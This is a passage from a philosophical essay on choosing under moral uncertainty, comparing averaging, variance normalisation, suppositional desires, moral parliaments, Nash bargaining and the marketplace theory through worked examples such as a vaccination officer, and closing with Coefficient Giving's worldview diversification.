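| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Switch | 0.5 | 0.5 each |
| Push | −0.9 | −1.6 |

She should throw the switch if it moves in only one direction, but do nothing if it can move either left or right with the same effect. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size and splitting the size assigned to throwing the switch between the left and right versions. Equal variance needs the same fix. The fix works for the switch, where the two versions obviously belong together, but somebody still has to decide whether two vaccination plans that differ in several details count as one option or two.

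### Mixing rankings with amounts

Often some theories assign amounts of value to the options and others only rank them. Combining the theories with comparable amounts first, and then weighing the result against the rest, can make an option lose because a person gives some credence to a theory on which that option is best. Suppose she has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that only ranks A above B above C. On a second theory, with a credence of 2/9, the options are worth 20, 10 and 0, and on a third, with 3/9, they are worth 0, 10 and 20 on the same scale. If she combines the last two first, C comes out best on them with a joint weight of 5/9, so C wins. If she gave up the second theory, the first would have 4/7 of her credence and A would win.

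MacAskill and colleagues therefore combine everything in one step. They rescale the Borda scores of each ranking to have the same variance as the other theories, treat theories that already share a scale as a group, and then average. Suppose the officer's wellbeing theory measures how much better one option is than another, and her other two theories only rank the options. Her averages are then −0.21 for Compel, +0.14 for Offer and +0.07 for Lottery. Offer beats Lottery because the calculation now includes how close Offer comes to Compel in lives saved. This seems better than ignoring what she knows about those lives just because her other theories are less precise.

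### When a theory leaves options incomparable

Some theories leave certain options incomparable, as Raz thinks some careers are. Suppose the officer has a credence of 0.05 in a theory on which saved lives and equal chances are incomparable. If that theory gives her plans no scores, there is no number to multiply by 0.05, so the expected choiceworthiness of every plan is undefined. Almost everyone should have a little credence in a theory like this, so the problem could make averaging useless.

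MacAskill and colleagues think that measuring stakes over only the available options helps when a theory can't compare everything. A theory might fail to compare music with friendship but still rank three vaccination plans, and if those plans are the only options, the missing comparison doesn't matter. The method doesn't help the officer if the theory leaves her own plans incomparable.

She can still ask whether any way of filling in the missing scores would change her choice. With *k* at 20, a credence of 0.05 in the new theory, and her other credences reduced in proportion, Offer leads Lottery by 8.8 and Compel by 11.4 before she counts the new theory. The theory could overturn the smaller lead only if it put Lottery ahead of Offer by more than about 175 deaths. None of her plans prevents anywhere near that many, so she can reasonably ignore the missing scores. If her credence in the theory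 were 0.5, a difference of about 9 deaths would be enough, and she could no longer ignore them.

### Asking what one would want if a theory were true

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, tries to avoid comparing theories. Makins proposes that a person ask, for each theory, how much she would want each option if she supposed that theory were true. She then averages the strengths of those desires, weighted by her credence in each theory.

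Makins describes a lottery winner deciding whether to give money to a malaria charity or to family members. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving to the charity scores 1,000 and giving to the family scores 10. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a family-centred theory, on which the scores are 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so the impartial theory determines the choice. But suppose the winner would not care nearly as much as the impartial theory requires, and if it were true would want to help the charity with a strength of 70 and the family with a strength of 40. If the family-centred theory were true, the strengths would be 30 and 80. The credence-weighted averages are then 46 for the charity and 64 for the family, which favours the family.

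All these figures measure one person's desires, so they share a scale even if the theories don't. The method also works for theories that don't assign numerical values. The Ten Commandments forbid lying without giving it a score, but a person can still suppose that lying is forbidden and ask how much she would want to avoid it. Makins thinks the method limits swamping, because someone may respond only moderately to a theory on which an enormous amount is at stake.

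The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that people can compare desires across different suppositions, but Makins points out that someone can easily want to go to the beach more if it is sunny than if it is raining. That seems right, although it is harder to imagine what one would want if Kant's moral theory were true.

More seriously, the method lets a person discount moral demands just because she doesn't care about them. If the officer would hardly mind unfairness even if fairness were all that mattered, fairness will hardly affect her choice. Makins accepts this because the proposal concerns only how people should pursue what they want, and others may still criticise them on moral grounds. The method may suit someone deciding what to do with her own winnings, but the port and hills residents could reasonably reject it for distributing public vaccine, since their chances would depend on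 how much the officer happened to care about them.

### Trials in simulated agents

Computer scientists have tried some of these rules in artificial agents. In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained simple agents on grid versions of the trolley problem, using voting methods that included a form of variance voting. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that can either rank moral theories strictly or leave them tied. In its example, stealing insulin is best on a utilitarian theory and waiting is best on an absolutist one, so if the theories are tied, the planner needs a further rule. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent should adjust its credences to the circumstances, separately for each option. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. Saving the insulin scores higher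 on both of the robot's theories, 1 to 0 on the first and 4 to 3 on the second, and the robot starts with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. But it has too little computing power to predict consequences well, and only the second theory has a simple rule about saving the patient. The adjustment therefore changes the credences to 0.13 and 0.87, but only for the option of saving the patient. That option now scores 2.61 and saving the insulin scores 2.2, so the robot saves the patient, although that is worse on both theories. Szabo and Modgil defend this by analogy with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The analogy explains the reversal but doesn't justify the choice. If the robot's predictions about the insulin are unreliable, it should correct the insulin's scores and keep a single credence in each theory. An average that uses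 the same weights for every option can never favour one that is worse on every theory.

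## Reaching a compromise between moral theories

The officer had to put her three theories on one scale to average over them, and every way of choosing a scale had drawbacks. People with different values often settle disputes without a common scale. Two parents, for example, can agree on a bedtime without measuring whose concern is larger. Some philosophers therefore suggest that a person in moral doubt should imagine her theories as parties who must reach an agreement, and do what those parties would agree on.

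### A parliament of theories

In 2006 Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, set out how the voting might work. The officer's parliament would have 45 delegates for wellbeing, 30 for harm-avoidance and 25 for fairness.

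If the plan with the most votes always won, the delegates for harm-avoidance and fairness could pass Lottery with 55 votes and offer the others nothing. Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which a plan with 45 per cent of the votes has a 45 per cent chance of winning, so even a majority has a reason to bargain. The table uses scores from the equal-range method, which gives each theory's best plan 100 and its worst 0.

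| Plan | Wellbeing | Harm-avoidance | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| Lottery | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Vote without a deal (45% Compel, 55% Lottery) | 45 | 55 | 55 |

All the delegates would do better under Offer than if the vote went ahead without a deal, so they have good reason to agree to it.

Deciding this way would sometimes select an option that hardly any delegate supported. Newberry and Ord avoid this by supposing that the delegates bargain and vote believing that chance will decide, while the person actually does whatever gets the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can suppose that they never do.

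In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is ordering dinner and divides her credence among four moral views.

| Meal | Only human welfare counts (0.40) | Vertebrates' welfare counts (0.30) | All animals' welfare counts (0.10) | Eating pork is forbidden (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
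| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Kira should order the pie under My Favourite Theory and the clams under My Favourite Option. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it, but that isn't obvious. Kira would enjoy the clams more than the curry, so 90 of her 100 delegates like the clams at least as much as the curry. The ten who care about clams have little to offer in return for the others' votes, unless the parliament is also deciding something else. The parliament is a helpful picture, but it does not determine which deal the delegates would make.

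### Nash's formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, get a more exact answer by leaving out the voting and using a formula from economics. It starts from a *disagreement point*, which is the result if the parties reach no agreement. A theory's gain from an option is the option's score on that theory minus the score of the disagreement point. The weighted Nash formula, named after the mathematician John Nash, raises each gain to the power of the person's credence in the theory and multiplies the results:

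(gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2) × …

The person should choose the option with the highest product, ignoring any option that scores below the disagreement point on even one theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries between options, and score a lottery by its average result on each theory.

Multiplying the two theories' gains favours options that share the gains evenly. With equal credence in each theory, gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 is more than 2 × 6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options and a disagreement point of 0 on both theories.

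| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Product with equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Option B beats every other option and every lottery when the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. If that credence rises to 0.8, the best choice under the formula is a lottery with a one-in-three chance of A and a two-in-three chance of B.

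The formula needs no exchange rate between theories. If we multiply all of one theory's scores by ten, every option's product rises by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The officer therefore doesn't have to decide how many deaths she fails to prevent are as bad as one death she causes. This also makes fanaticism less likely, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that it can still happen with some disagreement points. The result also doesn't depend on how finely she divides her theories, as it did under My Favourite Theory. If two versions of the wellbeing theory each have a credence of 0.225 and score the plans identically, their exponents add up to 0.45.

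However, like averaging, the formula can't use a theory that merely ranks the options.

### What happens if the theories can't agree?

When a union negotiates with an employer, the facts determine what happens if talks fail. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so someone has to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several options.

One possibility is to measure gains on each theory from the score of its worst plan, which is 0 for all three of the officer's theories. Compel and Lottery then have a product of 0, because each produces no gain on at least one theory. Offer has a product of 70^0.45 × 75^0.30 × 60^0.25, or about 68.8, and no lottery between the plans has a higher one.

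Another is to pick a theory at random, in proportion to the officer's credences, and follow it. This gives the same scores as the vote without a deal, which were 45, 55 and 55. Offer is the only single plan that scores higher than this under every theory, with gains of 25, 20 and 5. But if the plan can also be chosen at random, the solution is about a 92.5 per cent chance of Offer and a 7.5 per cent chance of Lottery. This raises fairness's gain from 5 to 8 and reduces wellbeing's only from 25 to about 20.

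The disagreement point could also be doing nothing. If nobody gets the vaccine, nobody dies from it and the districts' chances are equal, so doing nothing scores 100 on both harm-avoidance and fairness. On the same scale, it scores −80 on wellbeing.

| If the theories can't agree | Scores at the disagreement point | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst result | 0, 0, 0 | Offer |
| A theory picked by credence decides | 45, 55, 55 | 92.5% Offer, 7.5% Lottery |
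| Nobody is vaccinated | −80, 100, 100 | Lottery |

The officer has avoided choosing an exchange rate, but the choice of disagreement point now has a similar influence. The officer has good reason not to use doing nothing as the disagreement point here. Doing nothing already fully satisfies harm-avoidance, so that theory could block any plan that might kill someone, however little credence the officer had in it.

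Using each theory's worst result can cause a similar problem if lotteries between plans aren't allowed. Suppose the officer has a credence of 0.98 in wellbeing and 0.01 in each of the others. Compel's product is still 0, because 0 raised to the power of 0.01 is 0. She would have to choose Offer even though she is almost sure that Compel is right. If lotteries are allowed, the formula gives Compel a chance of about 93 per cent and Offer the rest. Someone who would never draw lots for a real vaccination plan could still use this result, by calculating the best lottery and then choosing the plan with the greatest chance in it.

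A bad proposal can also move the disagreement point. When the officer equalised the theories' ranges, adding Rush, the plan to force an untested vaccine on one district, made Compel overtake Offer. It does the same in bargaining if she considers only single plans and measures gains from each theory's worst result among the four. Compel's gains are then 50 deaths prevented, 36 fewer deaths caused and 50 points of fairness, which give a weighted product of 45.3. Offer's are 35, 39 and 80, which give 44.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the worst results only among options that no other option beats on every theory. This would exclude Rush, because Compel beats it on all three. But the same remedy works for averaging, so it gives the officer no reason to prefer bargaining.

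### Splitting the money and then trading

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use an imagined market to set a different disagreement point. Their *marketplace theory* develops what Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, called internal bargaining. Each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make deals. If they can't agree on a deal, they end up at the disagreement point, where each spends her share on what her theory recommends.

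Their first case, *Torn Up*, needs no deals. Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that recommends deworming pills for distant children and one that recommends soup kitchens in her home town. Suppose her credences are 0.6 and 0.4, and each theory considers its own cause five times as good per dollar as the other. If *d* per cent of the money goes to deworming, its expected choiceworthiness is

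0.6 × (5*d* + 100 − *d*) + 0.4 × (*d* + 5 × (100 − *d*)) = 260 + 0.8*d*

Expected choiceworthiness keeps rising with *d*, so someone who maximises it gives everything to deworming, which scores 340. On the marketplace theory, Jane gives 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens, which scores 308. Kaczmarek and colleagues think many people would want to split the money, and see this as a reason to prefer their theory.

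In *Procreation*, splitting would be a waste. Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people seriously wrongs them. She could fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money that go to each, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that the scores are

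total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*

anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If each representative funds her favourite cause, the two halves cancel out and both theories score 0. Neither representative would switch to bed nets on her own. For example, if the utilitarian switched while the anti-natalist kept funding contraception, total utilitarianism would score −5 + 1.5 = −3.5. But if they both agree to buy bed nets, both theories score 3. The marketplace theory therefore recommends spending everything on bed nets.

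The agreement changes when credences are unequal. Suppose Jane's credence in total utilitarianism is 0.7. Without an agreement, 70 per cent of her money would go to fertility treatment and 30 per cent to contraception, which would score 4 on utilitarianism and −4 on anti-natalism. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's formula without the exponents, since credences already determine each representative's share of the money. The formula gives 34 per cent to fertility treatment, 66 per cent to bed nets and nothing to contraception. On both theories, this is better than no agreement. Averaging the scores on this scale would give all the money to fertility treatment.

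Leaving out the exponents creates a problem that Kaczmarek and colleagues do not discuss. If Jane divides total utilitarianism into two identical versions with a credence of 0.35 each, the product contains its gain twice, and the share for fertility treatment rises from 34 to 41 per cent. Her moral beliefs haven't changed, so the way she divides her money shouldn't change either. Putting the exponents back would solve this, but credence would then count twice, once in dividing the money and once in the bargaining.

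The theory also makes morality less demanding than averaging may make it. Sue had a credence of 0.01 in the view that she must give away her $30,000, and minimising expected wrongness seemed to require her to give all of it. On the marketplace theory, that view's representative owns only $300. The other representative doesn't mind whether the rest goes to charity, so Sue may give it away or keep it.

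### When there is nothing to split

Some choices can't be divided between moral theories in proportion to your credence in each. In *Trolley*, you can save two strangers only by pushing a man called George in front of a trolley. You have a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which you should push him and 0.9 in one that forbids it, but you can only push him or not.

Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving the representatives lottery tickets instead of money. Before the draw, the representatives can agree on what the winner will do. No agreement about George would benefit both, so there is a 10 per cent chance that you push him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. The three also offer a version in which you do whatever has the greatest chance of winning the draw, so you leave George alone. This version is better, because a person who is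 90 per cent sure that an act is a terrible wrong shouldn't leave the decision to chance.

The tickets do produce a deal in *Mining Safari*, where a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. You are evenly divided between counting all animals equally and counting a canary as worth a quarter as much as a giraffe.

| Action | All animals count equally | A canary counts as a quarter of a giraffe |
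|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Protect neither (6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive) | 18 | 9 |
| Divide the bricks between the shafts (all die) | 0 | 0 |

If you divided your bricks between the two views in proportion to your credence in each, every animal would die. If you used a ticket draw instead, it would be worth an average of 15 on the view that animals count equally and 7.5 on the other. Both representatives do better than this by agreeing to protect neither shaft.

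The officer's plans can't be divided either. If she uses the tickets, she again starts from scores of 45, 55 and 55. Without exponents, Nash's formula gives about an 85 per cent chance of Offer and a 15 per cent chance of Lottery. If she chooses the plan with the greatest chance, she chooses Offer.

### How much is at stake

Bargaining can fail to reflect large differences in what is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who has a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is fine and 0.4 that it is as bad as cannibalism. Even if eating meat is fine, she only slightly prefers it, so it seems sensible for her not to eat it. But if her only options are to eat meat or not, and disagreement means the worst result on each theory, the weighted formula gives a 60 per cent chance of eating meat. The formula treats the step from worst to best as a full gain on both theories, so a slight preference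 counts as much as avoiding something like cannibalism. Choosing whichever option has the greatest chance is worse still, because she then eats meat for certain.

Similarly, Jane would still give 60 per cent of her fortune to deworming if it were only slightly better than soup kitchens on one theory and a thousand times worse on the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that, on both theories, her donation is a high-stakes decision compared with her other choices. This helps to explain why splitting the money seems right, but it also limits what we can conclude from her case about decisions where the stakes differ more between the theories.

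Bargaining can be more sensitive to stakes when it covers several choices together, because a theory's representative can give way where little is at stake according to her theory in exchange for getting her way where more is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who has two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory.

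| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the bargaining covers both choices at once, Jenny should let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories. If it covers each choice separately, neither choice offers a compromise, and the formula gives a coin toss for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the average score under both theories is 0, which is much worse than 9.

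Bargaining over every choice in a lifetime at once would be impossible. Newberry and Ord advise convening the parliament for decisions where the moral stakes are significant and the options fairly clear. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest including whatever combinations of actions the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both of her choices together, so she gets the better result. This is reasonable in her case, but it makes what a person ought to do depend on how far ahead she can plan. If the officer received the figures in time, she could decide on vaccines and next year's hospital budget together, and might then have to choose a different vaccination plan.

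Averaging avoids this difficulty if the theories share a fixed common scale. If the numbers in the table are in the same unit, killing the one person is better by 1 on utilitarianism and worse by 19 on the common-sense theory, whatever Jenny does with the money. But if someone has no common scale and equalises the theories' ranges separately for each decision, they would count both differences as equally large and get a tie. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that averaging rescaled scores has a similar problem. Measuring the ranges over a wider set of options would help, though the officer found it hard to say which options to include.

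### Is a compromise better than an average?

Newberry and Ord argue that averaging theories' scores makes compromises hard to select. Suppose one option scores 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. The third can never have the highest average because, however the theories are weighted, one of the other two averages at least 0.5. Newberry and Ord think the third may still be the more appropriate choice, since it is at least somewhat acceptable on both theories.

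Their voting rule wouldn't always lead to it, though. With equal credences, a vote without a deal gives each group of delegates an average score of 0.5, so delegates who care about their average score would turn down a compromise worth 0.4 to each group. Changing the credences doesn't help, because the two groups' average scores always add up to 1 and the compromise totals only 0.8. The delegates would accept it only if they disliked risk, and it isn't clear why a person should dislike moral risk more than her theories require.

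Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a related objection to the Nash formula. James has a charity budget and is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with helping animals. Let *p* be his credence in the theory that favours poverty relief, and suppose each extra dollar does as much good as the one before. If a share *s* of the money goes to poverty relief and disagreement means the worst result on each theory, the product is

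*s*^*p* × (1 − *s*)^(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so James should split his budget in proportion to his credences. But drawing lots with the same odds and giving all the money to one cause would produce the same average scores, so the formula rates both options equally. Few people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to draw lots. The formula protects James against backing the wrong moral theory, but it still allows a gamble that could turn out very well or very badly under every theory.

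The marketplace theory can answer this objection because it starts with each representative owning part of the money. Drawing lots wouldn't benefit either of them, so they have no reason to replace the split with a gamble. But this answer depends on the initial shares, and a critic of splitting could fairly ask why a degree of belief should give anyone property rights.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one form of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. This form sets the scale by how widely each theory's scores vary, for example by equalising their variances over the options that no other option beats on every theory. Their main reasons are the problem of separate choices and the bargaining formula's odd attitude to gambles. They think fanaticism is the best reason to resist this conclusion. According to Kaczmarek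 and colleagues, their published paper concludes more cautiously that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse than maximising expected choiceworthiness.

The milder verdict seems right, especially because averaging with rescaled scores also has trouble with separate choices. Bargaining helps most when a person can divide her resources and has no idea how to compare her theories, and least when she has two options and one would be a disaster on a theory she takes seriously. The officer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because Offer wins under equal range, equal variance and the more plausible disagreement points.

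### How one large funder divides its money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a funder and adviser that works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation through which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS. Coefficient Giving divides large sums among several "worldviews", which combine moral views with beliefs about facts and methods. *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people.

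Coefficient Giving generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, rather than measuring them all on one scale, and accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard. This resembles the marketplace theory, and Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the practice as evidence that proportional splitting appeals to people. But Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula, and some of its reasons for the practice are unrelated to splitting by credence.

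Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained the original reasoning in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He cited an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that bed nets could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that each dollar spent on campaigns against caging hens could spare more than 200 hens from cages. If each hen gains two years that are 25 per cent better, every cent buys the equivalent of a full year of hen life. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets, but if hens don't matter, the campaigns do no good. Any plausible answer seems to make one cause far better than the other, which looks like a reason to choose only that cause.

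One of Karnofsky's replies is that extra money spent on a single cause soon does less good. In some fields, he guessed, ten times the money might do only twice the good. Suppose a funder can make ten equal grants among ten worldviews, and a first grant does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 under each of the others. Spreading the grants produces 5 + 9 = 14 units. If ten grants to the best worldview do only twice as much good as one, putting them all there produces 5 × 2 = 10. So a funder may have good reason to split its money even if it can compare the worldviews and wants only to maximise expected value. This reason disappears if grants under one worldview do thousands of times more good than grants under the rest.

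Karnofsky also imagined people with different values agreeing, before any of them knew who would become rich, that whoever did would spend some of the money on the others' causes. This is closer to bargaining between moral theories, but it doesn't imply that the shares should match anyone's credences.

A funder can change how it divides its money without changing its moral views. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, and that its total giving rose by more than half. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts the year's grants for improving the lives of people and farm animals at over $400 million. In November 2026, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures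 would bring their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for expanded work on malaria. Reid attributes the faster spending mainly to the large increase in philanthropic funding expected in the coming years, and to the value of creating programmes that future donors can expand.

Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that the practice is a poor approximation to maximising expected value. Sempere would rather a funder estimated the relative values of projects and tried to equalise what the last dollar achieves across causes and years. Even a funder that rejects such comparisons can lose out by fixing its budgets too rigidly. Suppose $1 million would save 200 people this year but only 100 next year, and would help a million hens in either year. If human and animal causes each get $1 million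 a year, the funder saves 300 people and helps two million hens. If it instead spends this year's $2 million on people and next year's on hens, at the same rates, it saves 400 people and helps just as many hens. On the marketplace theory, the two representatives should agree to this swap even if they can't agree on how many hens matter as much as one person.
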